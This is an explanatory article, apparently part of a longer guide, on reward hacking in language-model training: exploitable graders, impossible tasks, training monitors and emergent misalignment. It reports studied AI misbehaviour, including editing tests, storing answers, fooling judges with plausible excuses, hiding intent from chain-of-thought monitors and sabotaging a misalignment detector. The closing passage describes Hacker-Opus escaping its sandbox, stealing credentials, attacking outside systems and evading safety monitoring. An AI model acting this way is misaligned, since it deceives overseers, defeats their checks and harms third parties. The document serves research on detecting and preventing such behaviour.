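EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models that learn to exploit graders on one problem don't readily do so on others. To check this, it fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5 percent.

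Wong and colleagues also used a Qwen3 model, with 4 billion parameters, and it learned to exploit their coding environment in every unmonitored run on their standard problems. The difference may have arisen because every problem in their environment had the same loophole. If 102,400 rollouts were divided equally among EleutherAI's 26 types and the policy tried each type in 0.1 percent of its opportunities, each would be rewarded only about four times, whereas a single loophole present in every rollout would be rewarded about 100 times. A model that didn't generalise between types would learn each one slowly. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess.

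### Why tasks must be honestly solvable

When no honest attempt succeeds, training can reinforce only exploits, and a low pass rate creates nearly the same problem. Suppose the policy honestly solves a task 2 percent of the time. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance of at least one honest success is

1 − 0.98^16 = 0.28.

The other 72 percent of groups would contain no honest success to compete with an exploit. The chance that a group contains at least one honest success rises to 73 percent with 64 rollouts and 92 percent with 128.

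Practitioners look for pass rates in about this range. For the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain gathered views from 18 people at frontier AI companies, smaller laboratories and startups that build training environments. Several wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One founder would accept a task that the policy never solves only after a second annotator had solved it blind. Another suggestion was to mix tasks with pass rates of 0, 5 and 30 percent, since the hardest may become learnable later. The person who made it also suggested perhaps dropping a task once its pass rate reaches about 70 percent.

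A minimum pass rate is useful only if the passes are legitimate solutions. A single success in 64 rollouts may be an exploit, which would make an impossible task look suitably difficult. Somebody should therefore read the successful rollouts, especially when there are only one or two.

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that resistance to reward hacking is the most important quality of an environment. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations". Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to build, though a rare complex software task may cost $20,000. Barber and Denain compare these prices with an estimate from the company Mechanize that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. A cheap faulty task can therefore waste more money in training than it cost to build. These accounts come from the interviewees themselves, many of whom sell environments.

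Wong and colleagues tested whether training on easier problems reduces reward hacking. They used three training sets of equal size, on which the untrained model solved 20, 38 and 49 percent of the problems. The model could cheat by replacing the function that ran its tests, a loophole that designers can close by keeping that function out of the model's reach. Without a monitor, 60 percent of runs on the easiest set ended up reward hacking, compared with 100 percent on the hardest.

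Easier problems reduce the exploit's advantage. If a passing answer scores 1 and a failing one 0, a policy that solves 20 percent of problems without the exploit averages 0.20, and a successful exploit scores 0.80 more than that. For a policy that solves 49 percent, the difference is 0.51. That remaining advantage may be why six of the ten runs on the easiest set still learned the exploit.

With ten runs per set, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The timing is stronger evidence, because reward hacking began about 70 steps later on the easiest set than on the hardest (p < 0.001). When the researchers doubled the easy runs to 800 steps, they saw only minor changes, so the extra problems seem to have done more than delay the exploit. However, they counted a run as reward hacking when exploits outnumbered correct answers or the model's accuracy collapsed,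 and more correct answers make the first threshold harder to reach. The experiment also covers only one small model and one loophole.

### Planted flaws and impossible tasks

The acceptance checks show whether an exploit is possible. Designers also need to know how often a model will use one and whether their detectors will catch it. Measuring this requires cases where they know a pass is illegitimate, such as tasks that are impossible to pass honestly.

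ImpossibleBench, by Zhong and colleagues, altered tests to contradict the written task. The "one-off" version changed one expected result. For example, a function meant to count certain numbers had to return 3 when the correct count was 2. The "conflicting" version kept the correct test and added a copy that required a different result. Agents were told to follow the written task and leave the tests alone, so an agent that passed had broken the specification.

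The researchers altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench in both ways. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest problems. The rates depended on the setting. For instance, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting contest problems from 92 to 1 percent.

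Hiding the tests reduced passes on impossible SWE-bench tasks to almost none, but it also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that treated the tested cases specially. When the researchers let agents stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

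Zhong and colleagues then gave judges rollouts known to be illegitimate. The judges caught 86 to 89 percent of those on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. Some agents had given plausible excuses. In one case, the task was to make a database tool use new option names, but the altered test required it to prefer the old ones. The agent followed the test and called this backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

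Impossible tasks can't show how a model behaves when honest work would succeed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this with 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of them solvable, and let agents read and edit the visible tests. Agents could pass these tests honestly, so the study looked for exploits with held-out tests, a check for edited test files and language model judges. People then reviewed the flagged solutions.

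On the 145 problems with sound tests, clear reward hacking was rare. OpenAI's Codex stored expected answers on 0.7 percent of them and Claude Code on 2.1 percent, while Google's Gemini CLI altered the test file on 0.7 percent. The other nine problems had faulty tests or tests that accepted only one of several valid answers. Codex stored answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a precise rate, but the result again suggests that tests that reject honest work encourage cheating.

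Held-out tests added little to the judges' findings in EvilGenie. Across the three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, meaning partial solutions that work on many of the tests without solving the problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristics passed all the tests, including the held-out ones. Some of Claude Code's attempts to store answers failed the visible tests, so a search limited to passing solutions would have excluded them.

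On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5, acting as a judge, caught every known reward hack and raised one false alarm. But the judges were tested on only 12 reward hacks, and the reported rates imply that only about four came from those problems. A judge that misses half of all reward hacks would still catch four out of four one time in 16. The researchers also didn't review most of the unflagged solutions, so they may have missed some reward hacks. The solutions were short contest programs, and ImpossibleBench's results on larger projects give more reason for caution.

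In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits so that they could detect hacking without a judge. They added a simulated file system to text-based games, with flaws such as a hidden solution, a bug in the game's code or a file containing the opponent's instructions. Their software records every action and flags any use of these flaws. Agents can still win the games without using them.

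Across 21 games and 12 models, agents used a planted flaw in an average of 17.2 percent of trajectories, each three games long. The models' averages ranged from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. In separate experiments, explicitly forbidding exploits reduced their use but didn't end it. In repeated games of Wordle, a model that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again.

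The flags record an agent's actions accurately but can misrepresent its intent. The software counts any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even if the agent opened the file while exploring and then ignored it. It also can't detect exploits that the researchers didn't plant.

Roth and colleagues found that exploits generally became more common as the games became harder, and the Reward Hacking Benchmark found the same on its harder variants. ImpossibleBench found the opposite, with more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. The likely reason is that an impossible task can't be solved honestly, so an easier original doesn't make honest work more attractive, but it does leave the agent with less code to understand before it can cheat.

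Before training, designers can use impossible tasks and tasks with planted flaws to measure how many exploits their detector misses, and correct the exploit rate they estimate from trial runs. If a judge catches only half of the exploits, finding none in 100 trial runs puts an upper bound of about 6 percent on the exploit rate, instead of 3 percent. During training, passing an impossible task or using a planted flaw should earn no reward, because rewarding either would train the policy to cheat.

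## Detecting and penalising exploits during training

Checks before training miss rare exploits, so developers also use a monitor, separate from the grader, to inspect rollouts during training. They have to decide what evidence to give the monitor and what to do with the rollouts it flags.

For a coding task, the simplest monitor compares the test files before and after a rollout. Other monitors examine the log of commands and network requests, the finished answer, or the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer. A file comparison is never wrong about whether the test files changed, but it detects only that kind of exploit. A language model used as a judge can recognise exploits that nobody has listed, but it is sometimes wrong.

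### Penalise, drop or log

Suppose eight rollouts on a task consist of two honest passes, five honest failures and one pass by an exploit, which the monitor flags. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The table shows how far each kind of rollout scores above or below the group's average.

| Response to the flag | Honest pass | Exploit | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it only | +0.63 | +0.63 | −0.38 |
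| Subtract 1 from its reward | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Subtract 2 from its reward | +0.88 | −1.13 | −0.13 |
| Drop it from the group | +0.71 | no effect | −0.29 |

Logging a flagged rollout leaves the training update unchanged, but developers can use the log to repair the environment or stop the run. Penalising the rollout discourages the exploit, though a false alarm also discourages honest work. Dropping it makes false alarms less harmful, because each one only wastes an example, but the policy doesn't learn that the exploit is unwanted.

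Wong and colleagues found that dropping exploitative rollouts can fail to prevent reward hacking even when the monitor makes no mistakes. In their coding environment, the policy could replace the function that ran its tests. They used exact labels to drop every rollout that passed this way with a wrong solution, but reward hacking still took over in four of ten runs. Rollouts that replaced the function but also solved the problem weren't labelled, so they stayed in the group and earned full reward, and the policy kept learning to replace the function. A monitor used for dropping rollouts should therefore flag all attempts to exploit the tests, including those in rollouts with correct solutions.

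The same three researchers had published a smaller comparison in December 2025, with three runs of 200 steps per method. Dropping with exact labels seemed to work there. None of the three runs was taken over, and the trained models reward hacked in 0.9 percent of test answers, compared with about 79 percent without any intervention and almost none with an exact penalty. Models trained with either method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. The smaller comparison could easily have missed the problem, because if dropping fails in 40 percent of runs, three runs will all succeed about one time in five. Its runs were also half as long as the later ones.

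### The Qwen Team's behaviour monitor

The Qwen Team had removed known leaks from its coding environments, but its policy still looked for existing fixes. *The Verification Horizon* describes the monitor that the team then added. For every rollout, software logs the commands, network requests, operations on the project's history, files opened or edited, and the final patch. The monitor checks this log against a list of patterns, such as opening the original pull request. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the leak it points to and the response. When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, training penalises individual tokens, which can target the shortcut without penalising the whole rollout equally.

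During training, an AI reviewer periodically inspects a sample of the current policy's rollouts, prioritising those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new shortcut that recurs, the team adds it to the list.

The table shows how models trained with and without the monitor perform on three versions of SWE-bench. A hacked pass is a solution that passes the tests but triggers the monitor, and a clean pass is one that passes without triggering it.

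| Benchmark | Hacked passes | Clean passes | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35% → 0.70% | 36.49% → 64.98% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76% → 0.84% | 50.73% → 66.33% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 20.61% → 0.13% | 33.43% → 50.27% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 28.57% → 0.56% | 40.22% → 60.53% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

A developer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have preferred the unmonitored model on all three benchmarks. Late in the unmonitored run, the pass rate could stay high while the clean rate fell sharply.

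The same behaviour monitor shaped the training and decided what counted as hacked, which weakens this evidence. The figures show that the policy mostly stopped doing what the monitor detects, but it could have switched to shortcuts missing from the list, which would count as clean. The reviewer regularly inspected passing rollouts, so a common unlisted shortcut is less likely, but still possible.

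The monitor can also count honest solutions as hacked. For example, a policy might search the project's history, find nothing useful and then fix the bug itself. If training only taught it to skip the search, the clean rate would rise even though the policy was no better at programming. Running both models without network access or later project history would help show whether programming ability had improved.

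In its introduction, *The Verification Horizon* attributes the improvement to both the monitor and the judge that filters out faulty tasks. The comparison is between training with and without the monitor, so it doesn't show how much the judge contributed.

### Penalties compared with cleaner training data

Testing these methods requires a measure of success that doesn't depend on the monitor. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an arithmetic game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives a solution file and a test file and returns edited versions of both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, or by changing the puzzle or the test. The researchers check every answer against the original puzzle to get its true reward, which they keep out of the training reward.

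The researchers first trained eight small models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then added fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, a common step before reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests, about 1.2 percent of which had passed by cheating. After fine-tuning on this set and then reinforcement learning, two models that had not learned to cheat in the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in more than 96 percent of their final test answers. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly cheated.

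Khalifa and colleagues tested remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All of them brought cheating below 20 percent, but their effects on true reward differed greatly.

| Remedy | Effect on cheating | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before fine-tuning | Stayed near zero | About 0.78, the highest |
| Penalise cheating during reinforcement learning | Larger penalties reduced it more | Recovered and kept improving |
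| Forbid changes to the tests, mild wording | Fell faster than with penalties | Settled near 0.40 |
| Forbid changes to the tests, strict wording | Fell faster than with penalties | Fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting, which permits the exploit during training | Nearly disappeared once the permission was removed | Fell early, then partly recovered |

If the researchers had looked only at the cheating rate, strict wording would have seemed a success, although the model had stopped solving puzzles.

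The penalties left cheating more profitable than failing. A cheating pass earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, while a failure earned 0. A policy that solves a puzzle with probability q therefore gains more from honest work only if

q > 1 − p.

With p = 0.25, the model has to solve more than 75 percent of the puzzles to earn more reward by being honest than by cheating. With p = 0.75, it has to solve more than 25 percent. This may be why larger penalties worked better. They also reduced cheating on other programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38 to 15 percent on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and from 14 to 3 percent on a harder set. A language model judged which of those solutions were cheating, and its judgments agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

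Removing the bad examples requires a reliable check of correctness only once, on a fixed set of answers, whereas a penalty requires detecting cheating on every rollout. Detection is easy in this game because all cheating changes a file, and a simple comparison finds the change. The experiment therefore doesn't test penalties from a monitor that makes mistakes. Removing the bad examples wouldn't have helped with the two models that learned to cheat without the fine-tuning.

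### What happens when the monitor makes mistakes

Wong and colleagues tested imperfect monitors, with ten runs for each setup. They trained Qwen3-4B without a chain of thought, so the monitors had to use its answers or its activations. A judge model, Qwen3-235B, checked the answers using a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. A probe, trained to recognise deception from unrelated examples, checked the activations. When the researchers penalised flagged answers in the coding environment, most runs still ended up reward hacking. The models trained against the judge solved 12.7 percent of the test problems, hardly more than before training.

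For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the exact labels. Simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of similar or higher accuracy at preventing reward hacking and preserving performance. A policy can learn to produce outputs that a real monitor misses, but, as with graders, it can't exploit random errors.

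The rewards show why a monitor with random errors can work. An answer earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, and the penalty for a flag is 3. A 90-percent-accurate monitor catches nine exploits in ten, so the average reward for hacking is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

At the time when reward hacking usually took over, the policy solved about 35 percent of problems honestly. If the monitor also wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns on average

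0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Wong and colleagues give the same two totals but mention false alarms only on correct attempts. Penalising only those false alarms would give about 1.45, which favours honest work even more.

More generally, suppose the monitor is wrong in a share e of all cases and the policy honestly solves a share s of the problems. Honest work then earns more than hacking if

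s > 2e.

If the monitor is 90 percent accurate, s must exceed 20 percent, which is about where the untrained model started on the training problems. A few extra successes early in training could therefore determine which behaviour earns more reward.

Hard problems can differ from the average. If the policy never solves a problem honestly, an honest attempt earns 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while hacking still earns 0.8, so training reinforces hacking on that problem. To prevent this, the penalty must exceed 3.75, but a larger penalty also means that each false alarm removes more reward.

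The same calculation shows why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a monitor. The table uses each monitor's error rates before training and again assumes a 35 percent honest success rate.

| Monitor | Hacks caught | Other answers flagged | Average reward for hacking | Average reward for honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
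| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Despite its seemingly respectable accuracy, the judge missed a third of the hacks, so hacking earned slightly more reward than honest work from the start. The probe missed about half, which made the incentive to hack much larger. These monitors could have failed even if the policy had learned nothing about their weaknesses.

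But the starting error rates don't explain everything. By this arithmetic, the 70-percent-accurate simulated monitor should have done worse than the judge, and it did at least as well. The judge's accuracy fell during training, by 43 percent in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges on those runs fell by 30 to 34 percent, even though the policy had never trained against them. Developers who keep a second judge for measurement can't assume that it will detect what the training judge misses.

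In the December 2025 comparison, by contrast, a probe that was right about 80 percent of the time prevented reward hacking in all three runs, while a simulated monitor with 90 percent accuracy failed in one of three. That probe, unlike the later one, had learned from examples of the actual loophole. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on answers from three runs in which the model had already learned the exploit, it caught 92 percent of hacks in advance and suppressed reward hacking in training. Developers can use this approach only if they already know the exploit and have examples of it. The researchers also tested the new probe on somewhat easier problems, which may have helped.

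### Making an imperfect monitor more useful

Judges that are equally accurate before training can produce different results when used in training. GLM 5.1 was right on 85 percent of the test cases run before training, about the same as Qwen3-235B. Yet models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while those trained with Qwen3-235B solved 12.7 percent. Fewer of the GLM 5.1 runs ended in reward hacking. More capable judges generally performed better during training, but Wong and colleagues tested only four judges. Letting the judges reason before answering improved results with Qwen3-235B but worsened them with GLM 5.1.

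Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop reward hacking at all. Heavier ones suppressed it more reliably, but they could outweigh the reward for solving problems. In the harshest setup, where the penalty grew with the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct answer, 40 percent of runs ended up producing almost entirely wrong answers.

The researchers then applied what they had learned to two other environments. In the first, patients asked the policy medical questions and suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The policy received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. Training made the policy more likely to agree with wrong suggestions, even though correct answers received twice the reward.

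A probe with the original settings did not reduce reward hacking. The improved setup flagged answers more readily, discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, and used easier questions. It lowered the reward hacking rate by 22.4 percentage points relative to unmonitored training, and performance by only 1.2 points. An improved judge lowered the rate by 23.2 points without affecting performance. Both results matched those of training without the loophole.

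The probe's accuracy hardly changed with the threshold, at 62 percent for the high one and 61 percent for the low one. The high threshold caught 18 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 10 percent of other answers, while the low threshold caught 75 percent and wrongly flagged 48 percent. Discarding nearly half of the acceptable answers wastes a lot of computation, but in this case it did little harm to what the policy learned.

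In the last environment, the policy wrote one-paragraph biographies. The reward was the sum of scores for detail, factual correctness and writing quality, with detail counted twice. The policy learned to fill the biographies with invented facts. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
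| Detail counted twice, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Detail counted twice, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Detail counted twice, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| All three counted equally | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The improved judge cut the reward hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, while the improved probe cut it by about 9. The researchers' overall performance measure is almost a plain sum of the three scores, and the unmonitored model still scored higher on it than the model trained with the improved judge (1.46 to 1.25). The separate scores are more informative here, because a model can raise the sum by inventing details.

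Correcting the reward's weights produced far more accurate biographies than adding any monitor to the faulty reward. Wong and colleagues likewise warn that monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment. Their results come from one small model and loopholes they understood in advance, so monitors may do worse on large training runs with many unknown exploits.

### Should a monitor affect the reward?

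The chain of thought can be useful evidence because a model sometimes writes there that it intends to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) studied what happens when a monitor penalises such reasoning during training. The model at first exploited coding tasks openly. Under stronger pressure from the monitor, it still exploited them at a high rate, but its chain of thought no longer revealed the intention.

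Some developers therefore keep graders from reading the chain of thought. They still monitor it, but only to count exploits, find flaws in the environment and decide whether to stop a run. This precaution may not be enough, because Drori and colleagues (2026), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that training on a model's outputs alone can also make its chain of thought less revealing.

Researchers disagree about whether other kinds of monitor should affect the reward. Those opposed argue that developers need at least one measure that training hasn't influenced. If the only monitor also sets the penalty, a falling exploit rate could mean either that the policy is cheating less or that the monitor is missing more exploits. The Qwen Team's results are ambiguous in this way.

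Training can still reinforce exploits if a monitor only counts them, which is the argument for acting on what it detects. The Qwen Team accepts that its monitor will fall behind the policy, so it keeps updating the monitor. Khalifa and colleagues recommend cleaning the earlier training data where possible and penalising tampering otherwise. Wong and colleagues recommend using stronger judges that flag answers readily. When the monitor is a probe, they recommend dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them. With this approach, they found no sign that the policy's activations had shifted to avoid the probe, although some runs still exploited errors that the probe had made from the start.

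Probes are the most disputed case. If training changes a model's activations to avoid one probe, other tools for studying its internal workings may become less reliable too. Nanda, who co-wrote the monitor study, argued in a February 2026 post that researchers should nevertheless investigate how to use model internals in training. He and his colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training against lie detectors sometimes made models honest and sometimes led them to evade the detectors.

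Penalties are easiest to justify when detection is exact, as with a comparison of test files, because any tampering changes the files. Even then, developers can often prevent the exploit by making the files read-only. Penalties based on the chain of thought are hardest to justify, since a policy can cheat without writing about it. Penalties based on judges that examine answers or actions fall in between. Developers who include such a judge in the reward need a separate check of a different kind, such as exact scoring on a sample of tasks or human review of passing rollouts.

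## Wording the instructions that accompany a reward

An instruction is part of the specification, and it can conflict with the grader. Suppose the booking task includes the instruction "Do not edit the tests", but the grader still accepts edited tests. If seven of eight rollouts obey and fail, and one edits the tests and passes, the update teaches the policy to edit tests and to disregard an instruction.

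Repairing the grader is the best fix, but when developers can't find every flaw, they can still change the wording of the instructions. They can state their intent more precisely, hoping that the policy never tries to exploit the grader, or they can permit exploits during training, so that a policy that uses one is still following instructions.

### Asking for the intended behaviour

More exact wording helps when the model lacks information, as with the cancelled bookings, but it helps less when the model already knows what the designers want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a small test of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 had to speed up a program that trains language models. METR tried four different additions to the prompt, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to reward hack.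 Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR calls the effect of the first three additions nearly negligible. The drop from 80 to 70 percent is a difference of two runs. Even if the wording made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 80 and 95 percent would appear about one time in three. The test is too small to rank the wordings, but none of them came close to solving the problem.

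Ignorance of the user's intention doesn't explain the result. After o3 produced an exploit on another task, METR asked it ten times whether its plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR suggests that its tasks are more like the environments where models learn to get high scores than those where they learn to follow instructions.

Later models respond unevenly to such instructions. Stricter wording almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating on one set of ImpossibleBench tasks, but banning exploits in the text games with planted flaws only made them less common. Another study used 8,993 generated scenarios, each explaining how the model will earn reward and making clear that the exploit is forbidden. When the exploit required causing serious harm and evading oversight, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and o4-mini still used it more than half the time. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and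 Claude Opus 4.5 used it less than 10 percent of the time, though they may have recognised the scenarios as tests. Rogero reports that current agents sometimes ignore such instructions even while citing them in their written reasoning.

Training can also weaken an instruction's effect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained Olmo-7B, a small open model, in flawed coding environments under six prompts, ranging from asking it to hack to telling it not to. It learned to reward hack under all six, soonest when the prompt asked it to. In July 2026, researchers in MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, added an emphatic ban on hacking partway through a similar training run. The reward and the exploit rate fell briefly and then rose again. In the transcripts the researchers read, the model never mentioned the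 ban.

According to Rogero, OpenAI and Apollo Research tested the conflict more directly by fine-tuning o3 on assumptions about what users and developers want and what the grading algorithm rewards. When human instructions and the grader conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so later in its training.

### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

A model rewarded for disobeying instructions on one task might disobey them on others too. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. In the original experiments, models fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice.

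In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that reward hacking can have a similar effect. They told a pretrained model about ways to exploit programming tests, either in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on invented documents such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic used in production and that allowed those exploits.

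The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a model that learned to cheat also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imagined bad actors and fake compliance with safety rules. When a user asked about its goals, it mentioned hacking Anthropic's servers in its private reasoning, then told the user it wanted to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. They had never trained or instructed it to deceive anyone.

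Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models and found consistent reward hacking but inconsistent misalignment. Averaged over six tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 4 to 6 percent in the most misaligned runs with exploits described in the prompt, and 6 to 13 percent in the runs that learned to hack from invented documents. Much of this misalignment came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, where the rate reached 65 percent in one run.

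In two of the four models, fine-tuning on the documents raised the average before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misbehaviour may therefore come from fine-tuning on documents about reward hacking rather than from reward hacking itself. MacDiarmid and colleagues saw no such rise in their model.

### Three remedies

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that three remedies worked: preventing the reward hacking, varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. Prevention means repairing graders and environments, which removes the cause, but only for exploits that developers find.

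In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, used as safety training on chat-like prompts, eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests. On some tests where the model acted as an agent, up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained. Safety training therefore has to include agentic work, or the model may behave well only in conversation.

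Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that permits the exploit, or even requests it, and drops the instruction afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues say that this reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in MacDiarmid's experiments, even though the grader still rewarded the exploits. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude as a backstop against reward hacks that the company fails to detect.

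In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method for fine-tuning on example answers. When the examples contained code that passed only the given tests, the researchers changed the prompts to request such code. The models learned less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the wanted skill. Prompts that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training gave better protection when used in training.

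A simple model shows why a stronger prompt might help. Suppose the policy uses an exploit in 2 percent of ordinary rollouts, training raises the rate to 90 percent under the training prompt, and the whole shift in log-odds carries over to prompts that don't permit the exploit. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that the policy uses the exploit divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Training prompt | Rate under that prompt before training | Rate under that prompt after training | Rate without permission after training |
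|---|---|---|---|
| No permission | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Weak permission | 10% | 90% | 62% |
| Strong permission | 60% | 90% | 11% |

When the prompt strongly permits an exploit, the prompt causes most of the exploiting, so training does less to change the policy's underlying tendency. But the policy still uses the exploit 90 percent of the time when the permission is present.

### Why permission might reduce wider misbehaviour

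That arithmetic concerns only the exploit, so it doesn't explain why permission would also reduce lying or sabotage. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that a model learns from its original training text to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. When training rewards cheating that the instructions forbid, it also strengthens the other bad conduct. If the instructions allow the exploit, using it is no longer a sign of bad character, so rewarding it strengthens the other bad conduct less.

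Their comparison of prompts fits this explanation. Prompts that strictly warned against reward hacking led to the highest rates of misalignment, and prompts that encouraged hacking led to the lowest.

An earlier experiment on emergent misalignment provides cleaner evidence because it varied only the requests and kept the model's answers fixed. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same insecure code with two sets of requests. In one set, the user asked for ordinary code, and in the other, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Only the first set produced broad misalignment under ordinary prompts.

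Other results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. If breaking a rule causes the damage, the emphatic ban in the July 2026 experiment should have made the model worse in other ways, but it had almost no effect on the tests of wider misbehaviour. Golechha and colleagues found that wording had some effect, but it was less clear than MacDiarmid's. They report the most misalignment on two tests "with inoculation prompts", a term they also use for all six of their prompt variants, including the bans. They ran each variant only once.

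### What spreads from one graded task to another

The July experiment also tested training without any warning or permission. The researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, in a varied set of exploitable coding environments without telling them about the exploits. Both learned to reward hack and did so more often in new environments. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Yet on MacDiarmid's six tests of misalignment, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed a test of interference with monitoring, even before training.

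The researchers produced emergent misalignment in both models by fine-tuning on example answers, so the models are capable of it. They suspect that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks and only a slight preference for using them. In an unfamiliar environment, a trained model would often try the first exploit it generated and then give up. But nearly all the environments involved software engineering, Kimi was hard to train, and the researchers acknowledge that a longer or better-tuned run might give a different result.

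In August 2026, Anthropic reported much more serious behaviour from a larger experiment. Its researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 production environments they knew were exploitable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had not invested heavily in preventing and detecting reward hacking.

In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, its instructions prohibited attacks on anything outside the test, but it attacked an outside system even after describing that system as real. In another, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons, but Hacker-Opus went ahead with an attack. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward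 function, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. Its behaviour resembles what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts according to what it believes its grader rewards.

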